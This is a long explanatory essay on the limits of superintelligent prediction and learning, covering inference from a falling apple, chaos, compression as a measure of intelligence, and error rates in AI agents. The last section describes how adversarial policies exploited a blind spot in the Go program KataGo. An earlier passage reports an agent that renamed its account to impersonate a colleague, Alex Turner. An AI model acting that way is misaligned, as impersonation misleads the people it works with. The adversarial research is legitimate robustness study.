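Writers on AI have argued for years about how much a superintelligence could infer from very little data. Yudkowsky set out one extreme in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average IQ is 140, distant stars start to flicker in a pattern that encodes one bit a second. About 4.2 million bits arrive in a month and a half, and a second batch begins ten years later. By then the scientists have two theories. The bits either form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space or describe a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The first 128 bits of the second batch are enough to discredit the leading versions of the grid theory.

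Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, by the third frame of a falling apple, perhaps not as the leading theory but as "a hypothesis under direct consideration". Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but he argues that human science does not come anywhere near that rate.

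A frame from a cheap webcam has about 7 million bits, so three frames could in principle single out one hypothesis among 2^(22,000,000). Three is also the fewest frames that can show acceleration. If an apple has fallen 0, 1 and 4 units at three equally spaced moments, it moved 1 unit and then 3, so it sped up. But any three heights fit some constant acceleration, so only a fourth frame, where the apple should have fallen 9 units, could show that the acceleration isn't constant.

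In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist objected that most of those bits have nothing to do with gravity. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is hardly more informative than one from a toy camera. After 20 frames of a falling apple, the 21st adds almost no information.

The frames might even count against Newton's theory that all masses attract one another. Two apples that fall side by side speed up equally and do not visibly move towards each other. At half a metre apart, the attraction between them is about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. In the 1790s, Henry Cavendish had to build an apparatus shielded from draughts to measure such a force. To explain the fall by attraction, the system would have to assume a planet-sized mass that never appears in the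 picture. It would be simpler to suppose that everything speeds up downwards, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. The physicist ended by revealing that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made by code that contained no theory of gravity.

The spaceship example is less damaging than it appears, because Einstein built general relativity on the same idea. He realized in 1907 that a person in a closed room could not tell gravity from steady acceleration.

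Several readers replied that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory. Its main equation fits on one line, and a superintelligence might find curved space no stranger than a force acting at a distance. The physicist answered that Newton's formula has far fewer symbols and is much easier to program. A reader pointed out that this confuses the length of a law with the time it takes to compute. A short law can be very slow to compute, and Solomonoff's prior counts only the length.

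Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a falling apple differ by roughly one part in a billion, which is too little for a webcam to detect. By Bayes' rule, the frames leave the relative probability of the two theories where the prior put it. If general relativity takes 20 more bits to write as a program than Newton's theory, it starts with odds of about a million to one against it, and no number of frames changes them. If the two programs are equally long, the theories remain equally probable. Yudkowsky's claim therefore depends much more on the lengths of these programs, which nobody has measured, than on the video of the apple.

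The physicist is right that no amount of such video could settle the matter. The evidence that did came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit turns by an extra 43 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree, and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. A superintelligence could have seen the importance of these numbers sooner than people did, but it could not have obtained them from video of an apple.

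### Learning from what was known in 1911

A fairer test would give a machine the evidence that Einstein had. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis had proposed such a test. A system would be trained only on what people knew in 1911, four years before Einstein completed general relativity, to see whether it could derive the theory. By 1911 astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for half a century, mathematicians had a geometry of curved spaces, and Einstein had published both special relativity and his idea about acceleration. We know the data were sufficient because Einstein succeeded with not much more. Unlike the apple example, this test would measure how well a machine uses data.

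A failure would be harder to interpret than a success. A machine limited to old books might fail because it had too little training text to reason well, rather than because it lacked the insight. In 2025 a team based mainly at the University of Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a family of language models whose training text stops in 1913 or at one of several later dates. Each model learned from about 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while leading models train on hundreds of times as many. Experimenters would also have to keep modern footnotes and later editions out of the training text, and avoid prompts that steer the machine towards an answer they already know.

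### The horizon of a chaotic system

A learner that had discovered every law of physics would still need to know the present state of the world before it could predict the future. In a chaotic system, small errors about the present grow exponentially. If the error is δ₀ at the start, then after a time t it is about δ₀e^(λt), where λ is a growth rate called the Lyapunov exponent. A forecast becomes useless when its error reaches some tolerance Δ, which happens at the time

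T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The limit is so severe because the horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. Measuring ten times more precisely divides δ₀ by 10 and adds the same (ln 10)/λ to the horizon, however good the instruments already were. Sotala likewise notes that predicting further ahead often takes an exponential increase in measurements.

Heninger (2023) calculates how quickly small differences in a ball's path grow as it bounces between three round posts on a flat, frictionless table in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Suppose two balls travel in parallel, a tiny distance apart. They hit a curved post at slightly different points, so they leave at slightly different angles and drift further apart on the way to the next post. If the posts have radius R and stand a distance L apart, the gap grows by a factor of at least 2L/R with each bounce. For R = 2 centimetres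 and L = 5 centimetres, that factor is at least 5.

The horizon formula then gives the number of bounces before the error is as large as a post's radius:

| Initial error | Bounces before the forecast fails |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 11.9 |

Measuring a million times more precisely, at the scale of an atom instead of with a good camera, adds fewer than nine bounces. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball for more than 12 bounces, and gives Heisenberg's uncertainty principle as the ultimate reason. This limit is stricter than the principle alone requires. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the principle would allow a precision of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which gives about 22 bounces. In practice, 12 is closer to what anyone could achieve, because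 the ball and the posts are made of jostling atoms. Even if the assumed precision is wrong by a factor of ten million, the answer changes by only ten bounces.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) generalize from such cases in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They argue that chaos can keep machines from doing much better than people even at tasks that people do badly, because no agent could do those tasks well.

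Much about a chaotic system can remain predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris at noon on a particular day next July, but it will probably be warmer than in January. Heninger and Johnson point out that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such statistical regularities. In some systems, however, the statistics drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

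Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, although they do not always do so, and nobody knows whether this chaos amplifies atomic-scale differences into different decisions. If it does, a machine could not predict everything a person will do, and Heninger and Johnson think this would make people harder to manipulate. That last claim is doubtful, because a salesperson cannot predict a customer's every word either, but can listen to each reply and adjust.

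### Weather and world events

Weather is the best-studied chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson say detailed forecasts are useful for about ten days, after which historical averages for the place and season are more accurate. Meteorologists more often give two weeks as the limit, even with better instruments and models.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features of the atmosphere, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large storms. If he is right, each improvement in measurement extends forecasts by less than the one before. For example, if the first improvement adds five days and each later one adds half as much as the last, the total gain can never exceed ten days. If all errors instead doubled every two days, each tenfold improvement in measurement would add another 6.6 days.

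In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) tested this limit using GraphCast, a forecasting model from Google DeepMind. For two forecasts a day throughout 2020, they adjusted the atmospheric conditions the model started from until its forecast matched the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days.

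Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments depended on knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim take the result as evidence that a good enough starting picture would allow forecasts far beyond two weeks. But an adjustment can also improve a forecast by cancelling the model's mistakes. When they gave the same starting pictures to another model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21 per cent, on the fourth day. Some of the adjustments therefore did correct errors in the starting picture, but much of the gain was specific to GraphCast.

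AI weather models may also be a poor guide to how far ahead weather can be predicted, because a model can smooth away small features and still forecast well for a week. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, made very small changes to Pangu-Weather's starting conditions. Such changes grow very quickly at first in physics-based simulations, but they did not in Pangu-Weather, so the model would wrongly suggest that there is no limit to how far ahead weather can be predicted.

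No equation gives the horizon for forecasts of elections, wars and prices, so the evidence comes from contests. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition open to people and machines that no AI had won before. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* treats as a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

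This tie may mean that people and machines are both close to the limit of what anyone could predict from public information, or that the machines are passing through the human level, as chess programs did in the 1990s. One year of results is consistent with both explanations. If the machines are well ahead in a few years, people were not near the limit, but if the scores stay level while the machines improve at everything else, the limit is probably close.

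### Controlling what nobody can predict

An agent does not need to predict what it can control or avoid. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim at a ramp that reliably returns it, and keep it away from the chaotic part of the table, rather than trying to foresee a long series of bounces. They score far better than a 12-bounce limit on prediction might suggest.

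Frequent correction can control even the chaotic part. Suppose a player could nudge the ball with a magnet after every bounce and use a camera to measure its position to within 0.1 millimetres. The error would grow to 0.5 millimetres by the next bounce, and the player could correct it before it grew further. The player could keep the ball between the posts indefinitely. With the camera but no magnet, the player could not predict the fourth bounce.

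Sensitivity to small changes also lets an agent that understands a system well steer it with small adjustments. In the early 1980s, NASA wanted to send ISEE-3, a spacecraft with little fuel left, to a comet. Engineers used small burns to set up a series of passes by the Moon, each of which magnified the effect of the last correction, and the spacecraft flew through the comet's tail in 1985.

To control a system, an agent must stay in contact with it, observe it often and have a way to influence it. Control is harder when others resist. If a general chooses between two roads by tossing a coin, even a superintelligent enemy will guess wrong half the time, but it doesn't need to guess if it can guard both roads. Such precautions are often possible, just as people build roofs instead of forecasting every shower. Chaos therefore limits an agent that can act less than one that can only make predictions.

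### Experiments that take time

An agent may have to experiment on the world before it can act on it, and many experiments cannot run faster than the process they measure. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, written by a physicist, argues that an AI with the same information as people could have found the laws of physics far more quickly, but that it would still have needed the experiments that supplied that information.

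Well-designed experiments can save a lot of time. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds cures an infection in mice, each trial takes a month, and the compounds do not interfere with one another. Testing them one at a time could take 85 years. An experimenter could instead give half of the compounds to a group of mice as a mixture, keep whichever half contains the cure, and repeat, which takes ten months. An even faster method is to number the compounds from 0 to 1,023 in binary and treat ten groups of mice at once, giving each group all the compounds with a 1 in a different position. The cure's number has a 1 in the positions whose groups recover and a 0 in the rest, so the experimenter can identify it after one month.

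No intelligence could do with fewer than ten yes-or-no results, because log₂(1,024) is 10. It also couldn't finish in less than a month if the mice take a month to recover. Showing that a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, unless an earlier sign, such as a change in the blood, reliably predicts the outcome. Researchers can establish that a sign is reliable only by comparing it with outcomes, although they may be able to use old medical records.

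When people already know the rules, an agent can learn from simulation instead of waiting for real-world results. A program can play millions of games of Go overnight because the game's rules are complete. Genewein and colleagues expect that AI developers may overcome a shortage of training data in a similar way, by letting systems generate their own data in simulations and in the real world. But a simulated patient responds to a drug only according to the programmers' model of biology, so if the model leaves out a side effect, repeating the simulation will not reveal it.

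## Compression as a measure of intelligence, and its limits

Solomonoff induction learns from few observations when a short program can produce the data. This link between prediction and short descriptions led Hutter and others to propose a practical test of intelligence, which measures how much a program can compress a file without losing information.

### Prediction as compression

A good code uses few bits for likely outcomes and many for unlikely ones. The ideal length for an outcome with probability p is

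−log₂ p bits.

An outcome with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits.

Suppose two forecasters each help to compress a record of 1,000 days, every one of them wet or dry. One forecaster just guesses, giving each possibility a probability of 1/2, so the record takes 1,000 bits. The other is right on 90 per cent of days and gives each forecast a probability of 0.9. A correct forecast then costs 0.152 bits and a wrong one costs 3.322 bits, which makes an average of

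0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits,

or 469 bits for the whole record. Overconfidence would waste nearly all of this advantage. A forecaster who was right just as often but always claimed to be 99.9 per cent sure would pay about 10 bits for each mistake and need 998 bits.

Arithmetic coding achieves these lengths almost exactly. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1. If the forecast gives "dry" a probability of 0.9 every day, a dry day narrows the interval to its lower nine-tenths and a wet day narrows it to its top tenth. After two dry days and a wet one, the interval runs from 0.729 to 0.81. Its width, 0.081, is the product of the three probabilities. Specifying a number inside an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w bits. A receiver with the same forecaster can use that number to retrace the steps and recover the weather.

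Developers train language models to minimize loss, which also measures how well the models compress text. As Tommy He (2026) notes in *tufazip*, a model's total loss on a text, in bits, is the length of the file an ideal coder would produce from its predictions.

A compressor can also be used to predict text. The widely used program gzip replaces repeated passages with references to earlier copies. In *Can gzip be a language model?*, Barry (2026) gave gzip some Shakespeare and searched for the continuations that added least to the compressed size. The resulting text had speakers' names in capitals and phrases such as "Pray now", but it made little sense.

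### The Hutter Prize

In 2006 Hutter began offering the Hutter Prize for compressing an extract from English Wikipedia. The prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, explains that a compressor has to find regularities in its data, and that the best possible compressor of an encyclopedia would have to "understand" all human knowledge. It also describes file sizes as "hard numbers", whereas intelligence is "a slippery concept".

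Entrants now have to compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of Wikipedia, within about 50 hours and using less than 10 gigabytes of memory. The score includes the size of the decompression program, because otherwise an entrant could hide the whole text in the program and submit an empty file. Each score is therefore an upper limit on the text's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

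In September 2024, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the record listed on the prize's page, with a result of 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original size. That is 5 per cent smaller than the best result of 2019. A later entry, *cmix-obias*, builds on the program they used.

Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* uses the same file without the prize's limits on hardware. Gzip compresses the file to about 323 million bytes. In September 2026 Tommy He's program tufazip took second place with 105,388,353 bytes, using a neural network as its only predictor. In November, Downing (2026) reported in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* that a dozen programs combining several methods could beat that score. Tufazip needs two Nvidia B200 processors and about a week to compress or decompress the file, so it could not win the prize.

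Tufazip's network has 163 million parameters. Stored at one byte each, they would take up more space than the entire compressed file, so the program sends only a 4.33-megabyte initial model and the decompressor reconstructs the trained weights. The compressor encodes a piece of text, trains the network on it and moves on to the next piece. The decompressor recovers each piece and repeats the same training, which produces the same weights.

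Critics doubt that the prize still measures intelligence. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether the winning programs learn grammar and meaning or just formatting, and warns that recent ones may be too closely fitted to the prize's one file. Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav’s fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!*, notes that the winners were predicting the next token years before large language models made the method famous. But *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* finds that the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years, and attributes this to the rule that counts the program's size. If a model is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text, it must compress 800 terabytes of text to offset the extra terabyte. The essay proposes that entrants instead predict future changes to Wikipedia, which nobody can have memorized.

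### Language models as compressors

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model trained mainly on text, to compress images and speech. With arithmetic coding, Chinchilla compressed patches of images to 43.4 per cent of their original size, against 58.5 per cent for PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent, against 30.3 per cent for FLAC. It could apparently pick up patterns from the data it was given even when that data was not text. But these figures don't include the size of the model itself, whose 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes.

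*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) compared about 30 public models on 12 benchmarks. Models that needed fewer bits to encode new text had higher average scores, with a correlation of about −0.95 between bits and score. This is strong evidence that compression and benchmark performance improve together across such models. It does not show that better compression causes better performance, because larger models with more training tend to be better at both.

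Later work suggests the relationship is less simple. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed attempts to predict performance on particular tasks from a model's training loss, and found that a straight line fitted well in only 39 per cent of cases. An average over many benchmarks can therefore follow compression closely even when individual skills do not. Training after the initial text-prediction stage also weakens the link. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that this further training made the model's probabilities on a set of exam questions less accurate, although it was meant to make the model more useful.

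In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) measured how well Qwen3 models compressed news articles published a year after the models' release, which they could not have memorized. The models needed between 0.60 and 0.80 bits per byte, and gzip needed 3.03. With its weights counted, however, even the smallest model needed about 4,800 bits per byte on the one-megabyte sample. He estimates that it would beat zstd, a better conventional compressor than gzip, only on collections larger than about 2.88 gigabytes.

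Compression can also guide a search for rules. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program without neural networks that uses an evolutionary search to find the rules that best compress a set of examples. Pattern-matchers with built-in core knowledge guide the search. The program solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, with 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Because the program combines compression with search and pattern-matching, its score does not show how much compression contributes by itself.

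### Entropy and irreducible loss

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that average compression has a floor. If a source produces outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, no code can use fewer bits per outcome on average than the source's entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has an entropy of 0.469 bits a toss. This is the average number of bits a predictor needs if it uses the right probabilities, and it needs more if it uses the wrong ones. The forecaster who was 99.9 per cent sure needed an extra 0.529 bits a day.

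Nobody knows the entropy of English, because it depends on true probabilities that are unknown. In 1951 Shannon had a person guess a text letter by letter, and estimated from the guesses that the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Tufazip's score amounts to 0.84 bits per byte. The figures are only roughly comparable, since Shannon left out punctuation and the Wikipedia file is full of formatting codes.

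Researchers see signs of a similar floor when they train language models. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and leave 1.69, the "irreducible loss", which Hoffmann and colleagues interpret as the entropy of text. The loss is measured in natural logarithms, so 1.69 equals 2.44 bits per token. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. An infinitely large model of the same type, trained on unlimited text, would have a loss only 13 per cent lower.

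The exact value of the floor is uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 and got 1.82 instead of 1.69, which reduces Chinchilla's estimated distance from the floor from about 0.25 to 0.16. Genewein and colleagues also say these curves eventually level off, but a minimum loss does not imply a limit on ability.

A skill that people value highly may barely affect a model's loss, while better prediction of punctuation could lower it more. Suppose a detective novel has 100,000 tokens and eight equally likely suspects. At 2.44 bits per token, the text takes about 244,000 bits to encode. A model that identifies the murderer before the detective reveals the name saves only 3 of those bits, or about 0.001 per cent.

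### Descriptions that nobody can shorten

Entropy sets a lower limit on the average compressed length of data from a source. Most individual files also cannot be compressed much, because there are too few short programs to describe them all. For a random one-megabyte file, the chance that a given compressor will save even 1 per cent is less than one in 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰. There is "no universal compression" (Mahoney, 2010, *Data Compression Explained*), because a compressor that shortens some files must lengthen others. It can limit the increase to one bit, which marks a file as stored unchanged.

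Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. In the early 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that it is also limited in what can be proved about it: for any system of axioms that proves only true statements, there is some number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above L.

Suppose a program of 5,000 bits can list every proof in the system. A programmer could extend it to search for a proof that some string has a complexity above 10,000 bits, and to print the first such string it finds. The number 10,000 adds 14 bits, and the search instructions might add 100. If the search succeeded, a program of about 5,100 bits would have printed a string that no program of 10,000 bits or fewer can print, so the system contains no such proof.

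Yet such strings are easy to produce. A person who tosses a fair coin 20,000 times will almost certainly get a string with a complexity above 10,000, but cannot prove it within this system. For the usual axioms of mathematics, L is probably no more than a few kilobytes. The Hutter Prize record is more than 110 million bytes, so no proof from those axioms can show that it is close to the best possible. No such proof can even rule out a 100-kilobyte decompressor that reproduces the entire file, although nobody expects one to exist.

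### Patterns that fast observers cannot find

These limits apply even to an observer with unlimited time. An observer with limited time may also miss short descriptions that exist. Cryptographers rely on this when they use a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret key into a long stream of bits.

Suppose a 10,000-bit generator turns a 256-bit key into a terabyte of output, which is 8 trillion bits. The generator and key together describe the output in about 10,256 bits. An observer with unlimited time could find this description by trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys. But if the generator is secure, no fast observer without the key can distinguish its output from coin tosses. A fast compressor that usually shortened the output could be used to tell the two apart, because it could hardly ever shorten real coin tosses. Every fast compressor without the key therefore needs about 8 trillion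 bits, roughly 780 million times the length of the short description.

With longer keys and longer streams, this ratio can grow without limit. The argument assumes that secure generators exist. Nobody has proved that they do, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

Ordinary text contains some material that looks random but can be computed from the text before it. For example, a web page may print a program's code followed by its SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit fingerprint that a computer can quickly calculate from the code. A language model that cannot do this calculation while predicting has a loss of 256 bits on the hash. Part of the "irreducible" loss in a scaling law may therefore be irreducible only for models with limited computation per token.

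### Logical depth and epiplexity

Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of how much useful structure an object contains. It is highest for random noise and ignores how long the shortest program that produces the object takes to run. In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure based on running time, called logical depth. An object's logical depth is the running time of the fastest program that produces it, among programs whose length is within a chosen number of bits of the shortest.

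Bennett's example was a table of the positions of the Moon and planets over a hundred years. It contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the work of calculating. Coin tosses are shallow because a program can only copy them out. Bennett also proved a "slow growth law": a fast process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, though a process that involves chance has a small probability of doing so.

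Depth does not measure how hard it is to find the short program. The output of a secure generator is shallow because anyone with the key can produce it quickly, but an observer without the key can learn nothing from it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Marc Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn.

Imagine every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. The observer chooses the one that minimizes

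length of P + average of −log₂ P(x),

where x is the data. The length of the best program is the epiplexity. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to this observer. A million bits from a secure generator have almost no epiplexity, because the observer can do no better than a tiny program that gives each bit a probability of 1/2. A million bits of text might justify a 50,000-bit program for spelling and grammar that leaves 250,000 bits unexplained. The text would then have an epiplexity of 50,000 bits.

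| Data | Shortest program | Logical depth for its length | Epiplexity for a fast observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion zeros | Short | Low | Low |
| A trillion coin tosses | About a trillion bits | Low | Low |
| A trillion bits from a secure generator | Short | Low | Low |
| Perfect chess results for up to seven pieces | Short | Probably high | Probably high |

The chess tables illustrate a paradox that Finzi and colleagues discuss. In classical information theory, a fixed calculation cannot create information, so the tables add no information to the rules of chess. But a learner with limited time can find strategies in the tables that it could not have worked out from the rules. This helps explain why programs can learn from games they play against themselves.

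The order of the data also affects how far such a learner can compress it. Suppose a file contains two random primes of about 1,000 bits each, followed by their product. The learner needs about 2,000 bits to encode the primes and no more for the product, because multiplication is easy. If the product comes first, it takes about 2,000 bits, and the first prime takes about 1,000 more unless the learner can factor large numbers. A learner with unlimited time would need about 2,000 bits in either order.

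Researchers can estimate epiplexity from a training run. The area under the loss curve is the number of bits needed to encode the data while learning from it, and the part of that area above the final loss approximates how much the model has learned. Finzi and colleagues found that their estimates were related to how well models later performed on other tasks, and they suggest using the estimates to choose training data. Epiplexity is a property of data for a particular class of learner, so it does not rank the learners.

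### The weakest hypothesis and the shortest

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) rejects the idea that short descriptions are the key to intelligence. He argues that a program's length depends on the machine that interprets it, so length describes the form of a hypothesis and not what it does. He prefers the "weakest" hypothesis that fits, the one that rules out the fewest possibilities.

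Suppose someone has tried berries only on a hill, where the red ones were poisonous and the blue ones were safe. Colour, place (hill or valley) and effect can combine in eight ways. The rule "red berries are poisonous and blue ones are safe" allows four of them. The rule "berries grow only on the hill, where red ones are poisonous and blue ones are safe" allows two. Both rules fit the evidence, but the first, weaker rule also covers berries in the valley. If a language had a single word for the stricter rule, that rule would be the shorter of the two, but each rule would still allow as many combinations as before.

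In a separate 2023 paper, *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett compared the two preferences on small binary arithmetic problems. The weakest hypotheses generalized correctly between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. He also proved that, if all tasks are equally likely, no other rule for choosing hypotheses does at least as well as choosing the weakest on every task and better on some.

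The result depends on that assumption about tasks, which Bennett defends by arguing that unequal weights would mean the environment favours some goals over others. But the no-free-lunch theorems rely on the same assumption, and the problems people meet are not a random sample of all possible ones. Bennett accepts that the choice of machine matters little for predicting a fixed sequence, so his objection applies more strongly to agents such as AIXI. Solomonoff induction also averages over all the programs that fit the data rather than simply choosing the shortest.

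Weakness also depends on an arbitrary choice of vocabulary. In the berry example, a richer vocabulary could express the rule "on the hill, red berries are poisonous and blue ones are safe, and in the valley anything is possible". That rule allows six combinations, so it is weaker than the other two, but it is useless in the valley. Bennett accepts that the vocabulary matters, but treats it as a property of an agent's body and surroundings, and therefore a real limit on what the agent can learn.

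Bennett also uses weakness to measure how much intelligence helps with a task. The measure is the difference in weakness between the weakest and strictest rules that fit. For the original two berry rules, the difference is two combinations. If only one rule fits, the difference is zero, and a better method of choosing a rule would not help. He concludes that advanced AI will be "safer, but more limited, than theorised". His argument supports a limit for each vocabulary but does not show that the limit for machines is close to human performance.

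## Errors in systems that outperform people

Some things are impossible for any agent because of limits on search, prediction and compression. A system that outperforms people on average can also fail at tasks it usually does well and make mistakes that a child would avoid. The tasks people can trust it with depend on how often it makes these mistakes and how many of them it or anyone else can catch.

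### Mistakes at the edge of ability

The LessWrong post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* argues that greater intelligence will not eliminate errors. It distinguishes knowing facts from knowing how to do things, and claims that even theoretical knowledge comes mostly from trying things and recording what happened. A superintelligence attempting something radically new will have no earlier attempts to learn from, so it will sometimes fail. Greater ability only lets it attempt harder problems, and there will always be harder problems to attempt.

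One reader replied that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong too, and asked whether mistakes at that level reduce people's advantage over chimpanzees. Another reader took the post to mean that superintelligence would be less dangerous. The author answered that fallibility makes it more dangerous, because it could kill people by accident as well as on purpose. The post is consistent with Yudkowsky's earlier warning on Arbital against treating a bounded system as only slightly better than people, which is the point of his comparison with a supernova.

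Another reader expected mistakes to almost disappear at extreme levels of intelligence, because a system could make them in a simulation instead. It could fit a simulation of atoms to its data, use that to simulate molecules, and continue through cells and people to the whole world. This is a reasonable hope for a bridge, which engineers can already model well, but less reasonable for chaotic systems or where exact calculation takes exponential time. The reader also conceded that a system could not simulate a more intelligent successor without building it.

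The post makes a good case that systems will keep making mistakes on the hardest tasks they attempt. But it doesn't give an error rate, and a system that fails once in a billion attempts is very different from one that fails once in ten.

### How errors add up

Even a low error rate can ruin a long task. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes N steps without a mistake with probability

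pᴺ.

This is where the earlier figure of 37 per cent for a 1,000-step job at 99.9 per cent reliability comes from.

| Reliability per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An error does no harm if the system corrects it in time. Suppose a system gets 99.9 per cent of steps right, and notices and corrects nine in ten of its errors. Only one step in 10,000 then leaves an uncorrected error, so the system's chance of completing 1,000 steps successfully rises from 37 to 90 per cent. If it corrects 99 errors in 100, the chance is 99 per cent.

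Dropping the independence assumption can also change the result. Suppose a system makes no errors on nine tasks in ten, but gets 1 per cent of the steps wrong on the tenth. Its average reliability is still 99.9 per cent per step, yet it completes 90 per cent of its 1,000-step tasks without error, because the errors are concentrated in a few tasks.

Toby Ord proposed a simple model for AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute that a task would take a person, its success rate halves with each fixed increase in task length. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80 per cent of 19-minute ones. The evaluation group METR had already found a larger gap between the task lengths for 80 and 50 per cent success in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long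 Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks that models completed 80 per cent of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time, which would be 10 to 15 minutes in this example rather than 19.

Ord later concluded that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success curves like METR's cannot show this. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 50 per cent risk of failure each hour, and half are easy, with a 10 per cent risk. In the first hour, 30 per cent of attempts fail. Most of those failures are on hard tasks, so only 24 per cent of the remaining attempts fail in the second hour and 19 per cent in the third. The risk appears to fall, although it is constant within each task.

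A longer task can make the same steps harder. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao asked for twice as many steps and found that accuracy on the steps both versions shared was lower in the longer version every time. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of data in the prompt.

### Errors that nobody repairs

Agents often miss chances to repair their mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some files. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

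An analysis of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, carried out using Claude, found that the original error typically came 18 per cent of the way through a run. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the final failure, but in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. Even when something flagged a problem, no response removed its cause. The figures show that many of these failures could have been avoided with information the agents already had. They exclude successful runs, where agents may have repaired many errors, so they don't measure how often repair works.

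### Go programs and weak opponents

A system's average error rate is a poor guide to how often it will lose to an opponent that deliberately looks for its errors. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its internal weights. One of their programs, trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, won more than 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

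The adversary played Go badly and lost to amateurs, but it beat KataGo, a program that had beaten professionals. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo failed to detect that the ring was about to be captured. Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help. Results against one kind of opponent therefore do not determine results against another.

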